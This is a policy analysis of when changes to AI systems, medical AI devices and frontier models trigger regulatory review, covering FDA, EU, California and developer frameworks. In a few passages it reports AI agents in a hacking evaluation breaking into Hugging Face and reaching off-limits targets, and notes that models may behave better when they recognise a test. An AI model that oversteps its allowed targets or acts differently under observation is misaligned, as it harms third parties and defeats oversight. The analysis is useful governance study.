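The FDA believes it would be difficult to judge in advance whether a device would stay safe and effective after most changes to its intended use or indications. A plan can therefore cover changes to a device's performance, but generally not to its purpose. The FDA allows exceptions, such as specifying that a device can be used with an additional component.

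### Comparison with the original version

The plan deals better than the AI Act with small changes that add up. In the intensive care example, the maker must compare each retrained model with the original device, and sensitivity must not fall by more than a fixed margin. Likewise, under Section 515C, a competitor that uses a device with a plan as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA authorised, not with versions later changed under the plan.

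The FDA also recommends that labels tell users about the plan and, after each update, what changed, how the device now performs and how they will learn of further changes. It wants public summaries to list the planned changes and the tests. These disclosures would address part of what Ferrario and Hatherley call update opacity. They argue that telling users about every update would overload them, and propose disclosing only changes large enough to matter for how people use the system. Clinicians would be told, for example, that alerts had become less reliable for one group of patients, but not about every bug fix.

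The FDA's plans can allow versions of a device to differ between hospitals, which raises another difficulty that Ferrario and Hatherley mention but leave aside. A nurse who changes jobs may encounter a device with the same name that behaves differently, although both hospitals follow the authorised plan.

### How many plans there are, and what happens after release

The FDA does not appear to publish a total for AI devices with change control plans. Its public list of AI-enabled devices does not show which ones have plans, so counting them requires reading the individual summaries. The trade news site MedTech Dive reports more than 1,000 authorised AI devices. According to the FDA's guidance, most submissions with plans have involved machine learning, but the guidance gives no figure.

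The evidence on recalls is better. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. Roughly 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. The study does not separate original faults from those introduced by updates, so it can't show whether change control works.

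An older FDA analysis of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 attributed 242 to software failures, and 192 of those (79%) to defects introduced by changes after the software's first release. Development methods have changed a great deal since then, and the figure is not evidence about AI. But it explains why regulators treat an update as a risk in itself, even when it is meant to fix something.

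None of these figures covers changes of purpose. A recall database records devices that failed or did not comply with the rules, so a device that works as designed but is used on the wrong patients may never appear in it.

### Off-label use

Clinicians can use a device for a new purpose without FDA authorisation, which is called off-label use. Federal law bars the agency from interfering with a practitioner's decision to use a legally marketed device for any condition, as long as the practitioner has a genuine relationship with the patient. For example, a radiologist may run the feeding tube software on a 15-year-old's X-ray even if the FDA authorised it only for adults.

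The manufacturer may not promote that use. If it put pictures of children in its advertisements, it would show an intent to sell the software for them and would need a new submission. It can share some scientific information about unapproved uses with clinicians, under conditions in the FDA's January 2025 guidance. If the manufacturer learns from its records that hospitals often use the software on children, that knowledge alone doesn't change the intended use under the 2021 wording of the regulation. So a new use can become common without a submission, an updated label or any public record.

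There are good reasons to allow this. Children and people with rare diseases often have no device authorised for them, since trials on small groups are slow and expensive. Doctors may also learn of a helpful new use years before a manufacturer has a commercial reason to seek approval for it.

Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, estimated that about 21% of prescriptions for common drugs in 2001 were off-label, and that 73% of those had little or no scientific support. Devices may differ, but the study suggests that uses left to professional judgement often lack the evidence a regulator would have asked for.

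A council whose staff start using a general assistant to judge housing-benefit claims is in much the same position as the radiologist. US device law does not regulate the radiologist's change of use, but the AI Act can make the council a provider.

There is a reasonable case for treating a council that repurposes an AI assistant more strictly than a radiologist who uses a device off-label. The radiologist can lose their licence or be sued for malpractice, knows the field and decides about one patient at a time. A benefits officer usually has no professional body to answer to, and may apply the same prompt to hundreds of claimants who don't know that an assistant was involved. On the other hand, a council can be held to account through appeals and courts, and most off-label decisions in medicine also go unseen. The case for stricter treatment is strongest where council staff use the assistant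 routinely, because then there is no individual judgement to rely on.

Hospitals also build their own AI models, which fit neither pattern. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Gottlieb thinks such models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

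### Chatbots that give medical advice

People ask general chat assistants about symptoms and medicines every day, and the FDA has no specific rule for this. Under its general rule, an assistant becomes a device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, so makers tend to disclaim that purpose. When OpenAI launched a health section of ChatGPT in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

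Such a disclaimer is probably not conclusive, because the FDA can also look at a product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. The 2021 protection for companies that merely know about an unapproved use covers devices that the FDA has authorised or exempted, and use by health care providers. A general chat assistant is usually neither authorised nor exempted as a device, and most of the people asking it about their health are patients. On a literal reading, the maker's knowledge of this use could therefore count against the maker. The FDA does not appear to have tested that argument.

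Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions from the definition of a device, but only if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's guidance on this exclusion, updated in January 2026, distinguishes software that supports a professional's judgement from software that replaces it. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for the exclusion.

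On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, describes a risk framework based on how far the software goes, from giving information to acting on its own, and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Covington points out that the FDA paper leaves open which functions count as devices, which is the main question for a developer deciding whether to let a chatbot discuss chest pain.

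The paper changes no rules for now. The FDA web page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and that it doesn't address whether the FDA already has the legal powers to do what it discusses. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with competing advice. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two dimensions but asks the FDA not to use the word "device" for software that falls outside the legal definition, which would suit the model developers and health technology companies among its members. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that in October the agency listed AI among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

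Such guidance has little to apply to so far. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. At a November 2025 meeting, the FDA's advisers discussed a hypothetical one, a prescription chatbot for treating depression in adults. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, they named "scope creep", meaning use beyond the intended purpose and the tested settings, among its risks. A patient using such a chatbot will probably also ask it about insomnia, alcohol or a divorce, and it can answer without being reconfigured.

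Some devices contain a general-purpose model that another company may update at any time. The FDA wants the device maker to evaluate the finished device, not just rely on the model inside it. It has asked how device makers could detect and respond to model updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about a model for device makers to refer to. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a filing would not authorise the model for any medical use.

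### The European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also ties a device to the manufacturer's intended purpose. For higher-risk devices, a notified body (a private organisation that a member state designates to check products) must approve changes that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. Anyone other than the manufacturer who changes the intended purpose of a device on the market takes on the manufacturer's duties. Article 25 of the AI Act has a similar rule, but it singles out deployers and the device regulation does not. The device regulation also largely leaves a doctor's decision to use a device off-label for one patient to national law.

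The most detailed EU guidance on change is MDCG 2020-3, from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities. Strictly, it covers only older devices that may stay on sale during the transition to the new regulation, until the end of 2027 or 2028 depending on risk class. A significant change in design or intended purpose ends this grace period. The guidance treats a new patient group or clinical use as significant, but not a narrower purpose. For software, it treats a changed algorithm or new diagnostic feature as significant, but not a bug fix or security update. An older AI device can therefore lose its place on the market if it is retrained, which gives its maker a strong reason not to retrain it.

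MDCG 2025-6, which the Medical Device Coordination Group published with the EU's AI Board in June 2025, explains how the device rules and the AI Act overlap. The two laws apply together, but the device regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's exception for planned changes. A planned retraining could therefore be exempt from reassessment under the AI Act and still need a notified body's approval under the device regulation.

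In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would remove much of this mismatch. Manufacturers could agree a change control plan with their notified body and then make the planned changes without separate approval. The proposal would also move medical devices to the part of the AI Act's product list where most of the Act does not apply directly, as the AI Omnibus has done for machinery. Parliament and the Council do not appear to have adopted the proposal by early December 2026. If they adopt it, device law will largely determine when a changed AI device needs a new check.

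#### Devices in EUDAMED

The EU registers medical devices in a database called EUDAMED. Registration there became mandatory on 28 May 2026, and manufacturers had until 28 November to enter devices already on sale. The module for reporting serious incidents did not become mandatory at the same time.

EUDAMED tracks changes more precisely than the EU's planned AI database. Each device has a unique identifier, and software needs a new one when a modification changes its original performance, safety, intended use or the way it interprets data. Minor revisions such as bug fixes need only a new production number. A retrained model that performs differently should therefore appear as a new device version. The AI database has no version field.

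For ordinary medical devices, the EUDAMED entry includes a risk class, a product code and the device's status, but no statement of its intended purpose. A reader can see that the software changed but may have to find the instructions to learn whether it now does something else. Because hospitals don't register their uses, off-label use is no more visible in EUDAMED than in the FDA's records.

### What could transfer to general-purpose AI

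Change control plans would also suit some AI systems outside medicine. For example, a vendor might sell a tool that recommends who qualifies for housing benefit, built on a general-purpose model that another company updates. The vendor could test each new model on the same 1,000 claims that officials have already decided, and refuse any model that rejects more eligible claimants than the first version did. It could also publish the pass mark and tell councils about each update. The FDA's review of the plan would be the most expensive part to copy.

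The objection is that a general assistant usually has no assessed starting point to compare with, as CERRE points out. A tool that looks for feeding tubes has a right answer for every X-ray, but nobody can set a pass mark for help with any office task. A vendor could test a handful of sensitive uses separately, such as ranking job applicants and judging claims, but it would be admitting that it expected customers to use the assistant for them. That could make the assistant high-risk from release under the Commission's draft reading.

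The change that matters most here is a new purpose, which the FDA generally keeps out of plans even though it is the normal kind of change for a general assistant. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists unclear boundaries of intended use among the risks the FDA sees in generative AI. A plan for the council's assistant could have covered a better model for summarising letters, but it would not have stopped staff from asking it who deserved the benefit.

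Off-label use might support the case for lighter rules. Doctors can use a device for purposes its label doesn't cover and are held responsible for the results, which has often helped patients whom no manufacturer was serving. Employers and councils could be given similar freedom with AI systems. But this freedom works in medicine partly because the FDA has already checked the device for at least one use, so the doctor knows how it performs there and which uses the label omits. Staff who repurpose a general AI assistant often have no such starting point, and the people they make decisions about have not chosen them the way patients choose a doctor.

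## What triggers a new review of a frontier model

When council staff start using a general assistant for a new purpose, the developer of the underlying model has usually tested it already, but for different risks. Before releasing a frontier model, the largest developers check whether it has certain dangerous capabilities and whether their safeguards are strong enough.

These reviews concern very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new laws, sets a lower bar. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model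 contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. A council that wrongly refused every benefit claim it received would cause harm far below either threshold.

Neither the EU nor the United States legally requires a licence to release a frontier model. Most reviews are voluntary or part of a duty to publish information, so the developer usually judges whether a change is big enough to reopen a review.

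### The developers' own triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework whose current version took effect on 8 July, uses both a schedule and two events to trigger reviews. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and any internal models that it thinks pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier report. The reports always cover internal models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research.

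The first trigger is the public release of a model that Anthropic judges significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed publicly. The second is a finding that a model used internally could pose significantly greater risks of automating AI research or of high-stakes misalignment, where an AI system in a sensitive position might sabotage something important. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish an analysis.

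Anthropic's thresholds take some account of how people use a model. Anthropic counts a system as a high-stakes misalignment risk if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least moderate ability to act on its own and conceal what it is doing. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies and perhaps later in governments. An existing model could therefore cross the threshold if a ministry adopted it and gave it access to its systems. But neither event covers that change, so Anthropic might not address it until the next Risk Report, up to six months later.

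OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer to covering repurposing. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks the existing safeguards report doesn't address. Its examples include new frontier models, agents that substantially advance the frontier, updates with unexpectedly large gains, and "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes earlier reports inapplicable. Such changes include allowing customers to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make it up) and adding significant features.

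For example, suppose OpenAI connected an existing assistant to laboratory equipment. This should trigger a new review, because OpenAI's highest biological threshold covers models that can make a biological threat when connected to tools and equipment. Connecting the assistant to a council's case files would not trigger one, because no threshold concerns benefit decisions. In doubtful cases, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

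The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases new reviews mainly on a model's capabilities. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. It also reviews large-scale internal deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability in AI research. The framework has no direct equivalent of OpenAI's trigger for changed deployment conditions.

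Companies can also rewrite their triggers. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the May version changed the rules on analysing individual models between Risk Reports. It keeps earlier versions online, many with the changes marked, which is more than the EU database must do for its entries. Anthropic (2026) also records in its public log that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months.

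The consequences of a review can change as well. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. A Risk Report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, but a bad result no longer leads automatically to a pause.

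### Laws that require a report

Under the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, developers that sign must give the AI Office a Model Report on each model with systemic risk. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the reasons for accepting the model's risks no longer hold. OpenAI gives three examples: further training materially changes the model's capabilities, "the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems" materially increase risk, or a serious incident occurs. If a developer deliberately changes a model, the code requires it to finish updating the report before putting the changed model on the market.

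The code is therefore one of the few instruments under which a new use can trigger a new review of a frontier model. It is less clear how far this applies to customers' uses. OpenAI's example seems to concern its own products, so it may not cover a customer that builds the model into the control system of a water plant. The general test might still cover that case, but only if OpenAI learned of it, and developers see only part of what their customers do. A customer that fine-tunes the model will seldom use enough computing power to have to produce its own Model Report.

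OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but this scheduled check is poorly suited to catching repurposed models. The company considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. A model whose customers have moved from drafting emails to running industrial equipment could qualify for the first exception, because the model itself has not changed.

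California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must state the model's intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. This makes a model's purpose public, somewhat like the intended purpose field in the EU database.

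The trigger, however, is a modification of the model. Unlike the EU's test for substantial modification, it does not include a change of purpose. If a developer began to market an existing model for military planning, the model's published list of intended uses would be out of date, but the law does not clearly require a new report.

SB 53 lets developers decide when a modification is substantial, but large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide. OpenAI's framework under the law, the Frontier Governance Framework, does not use the phrase "substantially modified". Under the closest provision, OpenAI may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risk profile has materially changed. An outsider could not predict from this whether a new tool or a longer-running agent would lead to a new report.

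Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. This duty applies even if the model has not changed.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, resemble the California law and appear to use much the same trigger for reports. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit, which could help catch unnoticed changes because it takes place whether or not the developer thinks anything has changed. An auditor could ask why the developer decided that a new tool did not substantially modify its model.

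### Federal testing in the United States

As of early December 2026, no federal law or regulation appears to require developers to have frontier models tested or approved. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of 2 June 2026, told agencies to design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", and can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Under the order's terms, this part does not authorize mandatory licensing.

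The administration completed the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, outsiders still did not know which models it covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework does not restrict open models after their release, and quotes a description of it as a "pre-release cooperation mechanism". If that is right, a new use of a released model, even an attack on a power grid, would not reopen the federal review.

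Critics dispute whether the scheme is voluntary in practice. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited, government-vetted group. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". An article in Just Security argues that a mandatory scheme would need a basis in statute, and that courts would quickly block one without it. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a bill described in Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, would add independent audits and security testing.

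The organisation of federal testing is also unsettled. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

The administration has also intervened after a release, barring foreigners in June 2026 from using Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the directive came three days after the launch, partly because of a disagreement over a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) that adversaries might exploit. The reported concerns were about the safeguards and who had access, and the action did not depend on Anthropic changing the model. Transformer's *Washington made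 a frontier AI model disappear* says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments but calls this system arbitrary and after the fact.

### Usage policies as limits on purpose

A developer's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do, is the closest thing to a limit on a general-purpose model's purpose. Developers keep this policy largely separate from their frontier reviews. Anthropic's scaling policy, for example, covers only catastrophic risks, and the company addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal effects.

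In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasive capabilities in its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle the risk by other means, including a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. If OpenAI lifted that ban, the model would be no more persuasive, and the Preparedness Framework would not require a review. The EU code does cover harmful manipulation, so OpenAI might have to update its Model Report, although it describes its approach to that risk as exploratory.

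Companies relax limits on how their models may be used. In January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies, while keeping bans on developing weapons and harming people. This changed how customers were allowed to use models that were already available.

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense was also about permitted uses. According to Transformer, Anthropic wanted some safeguards on the military's use of Claude, and the government responded by calling the company a supply chain risk. Transformer suspects that this dispute, more than alarm about the model, explains the later action against Fable 5. A test of the model's capabilities would not have settled the disagreement over terms of use.

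Anthropic's policy would have given the company one chance to review such a deal. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, checks that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with it. Unusually, this check happens before the new use begins. But the officer is checking for catastrophic risk, so a contract that let the military use Claude to analyse intercepted messages might pass without any new evaluation.

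If Anthropic had agreed to drop a restriction, it would have had to report the change afterwards only if the change was noteworthy and the restriction was a risk mitigation described in a Risk Report. Anthropic already exempts some trusted users from the filters that block dangerous requests. Its non-binding 2024 plans for such exemptions involved vetting the customer's trustworthiness and the benefits of the proposed use. That is close to approving a purpose, though only for customers who need weaker safeguards.

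Editing a usage policy can matter more under the EU's rules for high-risk systems than under any frontier framework. If an AI assistant's vendor deletes the sentence that excludes decisions about benefits, those decisions could become part of the assistant's intended purpose under the Commission's draft reading and make it high-risk. The frontier frameworks would not require a new review, because the edit adds no dangerous capability to the model.

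The table applies four of the instruments to changes that leave the model itself as it was.

| Change | Anthropic | OpenAI | EU code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer adds a powerful tool | Next Risk Report | Yes, if earlier reports no longer apply | Yes, if the reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold | Only if the developer counts it as a substantial modification |
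| The developer's staff let the model do research on its own for long periods | Within 30 days, if the risks are significantly greater | Yes, if the agent substantially advances the frontier | Possibly, for risks of escaping oversight | In regular summaries to the state |
| A customer lets an agent run for days instead of minutes | No specific trigger | No specific trigger | Only if the developer learns of it and it undermines the report | No |
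| The developer lifts a restriction for one military customer | Contract review, then perhaps the next Risk Report | Yes, if the safeguards report no longer applies | Yes, if the reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold | Probably not, since reports list only general restrictions |
| Council staff start judging benefit claims | No | No | No | No |

### Whether capability is the right trigger

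Capability is a sensible trigger for review when the concern is catastrophic misuse, because someone trying to make a biological weapon will ignore the model's stated purpose. A developer can also test a capability once instead of reviewing every system built on its model. OpenAI therefore tries to measure the most an attacker could get out of a model by testing with the strongest settings, the best available supporting software, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If the model still can't help much with a weapon, a customer's new purpose is unlikely to change that. For open-weight models, the test before release is also the last chance to act, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

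A model's abilities depend partly on its tools and setting. OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a released model, and it reassesses its evaluations as techniques improve. *Path to Astra* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model with critical hacking abilities, meaning that "with the right tools and access" it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. The published results come from a version with Daybreak Blue access, a programme for defenders, while ordinary users get a more restricted version. The rating therefore already describes the model together with its tools and access.

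The setting matters even more when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. In 2026, OpenAI agents running a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented this, so the same model was probably more dangerous inside the laboratory than outside it. OpenAI later built tests based on the incident and ran them without those safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach off-limits targets in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none. Astra is the more capable hacker, so a review based on capability alone would have wrongly rated it as more dangerous than Sol for this risk. However, OpenAI designed the tests and ran them on its own models, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

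OpenAI responded partly with rules that depend on the setting. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and all of Astra's tool use. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI also plans to revise its Preparedness Framework to better reflect the environments its models operate in.

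Using both triggers seems better than choosing one. Capability can identify the few models that need close attention, and for those models a new tool, longer unsupervised operation or a lifted restriction could reopen the review. OpenAI's trigger for changed deployment conditions already works roughly like this for changes the company makes itself. Extending it to changes customers make would be harder, because a developer can't reassess a model every time someone connects it to a new database. It might work to cover only customers that give a highly capable model control over something critical, such as a power grid or a military network, and to require them by contract to tell the developer first.

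## How unreported changes are found, and proposals to catch more of them

A contract that requires customers to report new uses helps only if they comply. If they don't, someone else has to notice the change, and the developer, the customer, the authorities and the people affected each see only part of it.

### Who can see a new use

A company that hosts a model has account details, traffic volumes and usually, at least for a while, the prompts and answers, but little context for interpreting them. Hundreds of prompts containing CVs might come from a recruiter ranking applicants or from a careers adviser helping students improve theirs. If a software vendor builds the model into its own product, the developer sees the vendor's account but often can't tell the vendor's customers apart. Some business customers also negotiate terms that bar the developer from storing prompts. Once people download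 a model's weights and run it on their own machines, the developer sees none of this information.

The European Union took some account of this difference in the AI Omnibus. The preamble lists possible safeguards under the new ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. For companies that keep control of a system through a platform or web interface, these include tracking and reporting misuse within the limits of privacy law. Whether a correction is reasonable depends partly on how the company released the system, for example as open source.

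That passage concerns one banned use. CERRE asks more broadly whether vendors must monitor their customers to detect modifications, and wants the AI Office to answer. A third party that modifies a system has no direct duty to tell the original provider.

The council in the housing-benefit example is better placed than the vendor to notice a change of purpose, because it holds the claim files and can ask its staff what they do. But the officers who type the questions are the ones who know how the system is used. A manager may see only that cases close faster. The IT department may see only that people use the licence, and it doesn't see even that if officers paste claims into their personal accounts.

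An authority works mostly from what others send it, such as register entries, incident reports and complaints. It can demand logs, but it needs a reason to pick one council out of hundreds. The letter a claimant gets normally doesn't mention what role an assistant played.

### What the monitoring duties look for

The AI Act requires companies and authorities to collect information after release, but the duties below cover only high-risk systems. They produce no information about a general assistant that its vendor has kept out of that category.

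The AI Act requires providers to run a post-market monitoring system, according to *Article 72* on the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site for the Act. The monitoring system collects and analyses data from deployers or other sources on the AI system's performance throughout its life, to check that it still meets requirements such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the AI system interacts with other AI systems, which could help in CERRE's hospital example.

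The article does not require providers to check whether customers still use a system for its intended purpose. A provider might notice a change if, for instance, a hiring tool starts receiving performance reviews instead of CVs. But if a retailer uses the tool to pick managers from ordinary CVs, the data look much as they did before. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for listed uses begin, to publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans. Adding a question to the template about what customers actually do with the system would take little effort.

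The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers, in paragraph 5, to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and to inform the provider where relevant. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system according to the instructions may create a risk, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority, and stop using the system. Read literally, paragraph 5 does not require a deployer that has departed from the instructions to report itself, although that deployer is breaking paragraph 1, which requires it to follow the instructions.

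The logging rule is more useful for finding a new purpose. Deployers must keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months, so an investigator who already suspects a change may be able to reconstruct it from them.

Providers must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. They normally have 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or infrastructure disruption. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets as within 24 hours.

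The same draft limits reportable harm to cases within a system's intended purpose or reasonably foreseeable misuse, and leaves out incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use" by users. Within those limits, it describes a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as the provider's documentation states. So the more unusual a repurposing is, the less likely it is to produce a report. An assistant that wrongly refuses benefit claims would have to be reported only if the system was high-risk and its provider could have foreseen that officials would use it this way.

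A second limit, which matters as much for individual decisions, is that the European Commission's draft would require reports only for rights infringements that interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale. One of the draft's examples of indirect harm is a credit scoring system that wrongly marks a person as unreliable, after which a lender refuses a loan. That case seems to meet the test for causation but not the one for scale. The Commission reasons, sensibly, that authorities could otherwise receive a stream of reports that need no action. But a pattern of wrong refusals becomes visible only if someone adds up the individual cases, and the draft does not give anyone that job.

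Reporting is uncertain even for dramatic events. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

### What developers' usage studies show

Developers publish statistics on how people use their assistants. Anthropic's Clio, a tool described in 2024, uses a model to note features of each conversation, such as its topic. It then groups similar conversations, writes a short description of each group without personal details, and discards groups that come from too few users. No employee needs to read the conversations.

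The most relevant result for repurposing comes from a study of university teaching that Anthropic published in August 2025. The company analyzed about 74,000 Claude conversations from accounts with higher education email addresses, collected in May and June of that year. Most concerned course materials, but about 7% concerned assessing students' work. In nearly half of those grading conversations, users handed over most of the task to Claude. The AI Act lists evaluating learning outcomes as a high-risk use, and people were already using a general assistant to help with it.

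The figure suggests that some teachers go further than those in CERRE's university example, who use an assistant only for exam questions and sample solutions. It does not show that anyone broke the law, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and some of these teachers may have wanted a second opinion on a draft comment rather than a mark.

OpenAI and academic economists published a larger study of ChatGPT in September 2025. Automated classifiers sorted more than a million conversations by purpose, and the researchers did not read the messages. By mid-2025 more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, and writing made up about 40% of the work messages. Categories this broad are little help in finding unreported changes, since a letter refusing housing benefit and a wedding invitation both count as writing. The study also covered only personal plans, so it would exclude a council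 with a business licence.

The privacy protections limit what a developer can find out. A developer that drops small groups and removes identifying details can learn that teachers grade with its assistant, but not which university allows it. To identify the council, the developer would have to link prompts to customers and examine text that contains claimants' incomes, illnesses and family circumstances. Claimants gave the council these details to get a benefit, and EU data protection law generally bars a vendor that handles them on the council's behalf from using them for its own purposes.

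Accuracy is another cost. Suppose a vendor has 100,000 business customers, of which 1,000 use its assistant for high-risk decisions. It runs a classifier that catches 90% of those customers and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

- correct flags: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900
- false flags: 0.02 × 99,000 = 1,980

About two-thirds of the flagged customers would have done nothing unusual, so reporting every flagged customer to an authority would be unfair and waste the authority's time. A vendor could instead send each one an automatic message explaining that ranking applicants or judging claims may make the customer a provider under the AI Act. Nobody would have to read the prompts, and managers who hadn't known about the practice would learn of it. But vendors have a reason not to send these messages, because they would be evidence that the vendor knew about the practice too.

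### Reviewing small changes together

The periodic review that CERRE suggests would cover a series of small updates together, and developers could keep releasing routine updates between reviews. A yearly comparison with the original version would catch the recruitment tool whose error rate rose gradually over six updates.

The vendor would have to keep the original test set and results and rerun the tests, which costs little for an applicant-ranking tool but a lot for a medical device that needs new clinical data. CERRE accepts that this extra burden counts against the idea. A larger problem is that a general assistant usually has no assessed version to compare with, and its purpose can change without any update.

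In a variant for deployers, each department would list what it uses its assistants for once a year and compare the list with the previous one. This might take a team an hour. However, a use that started just after one review would go unexamined for nearly a year, and staff might leave out a practice they suspected was forbidden.

### Purposes that someone can test

Ferrario recommends that providers state a system's intended purpose precisely enough that it can be tested. The suggested fields include the context of use, the people affected, explicit exclusions, and assumptions such as the human oversight the system depends on. Ferrario also recommends including version identifiers in records and specifying, for any finding that two systems are equivalent, how long it holds and what would require reassessing it.

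A purpose statement such as "supports housing officers with correspondence" is hard to test. A better statement would be that the tool summarises letters and claim files, that an officer opens the original file before every decision, and that the tool does not assess eligibility. An auditor could check a sample of logs to see whether the tool assesses eligibility. Checking whether officers open the files is even easier, because many case management systems record who opened which document, so the auditor doesn't need to read any prompts. If officers used to open 95% of files before deciding and now open 30%, the reason for exempting the tool probably no longer applies.

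Ferrario admits that the intended use of generative systems is vague and that the paperwork may become prohibitive. A vendor with millions of customers cannot describe each one's work. Vendors also have an incentive to exclude uses, because exclusions can free them from most of their duties. It would therefore make more sense for the deployer to write the detailed statement of intended use. A council, for example, would need a page or two per assistant.

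### Assessments that expire

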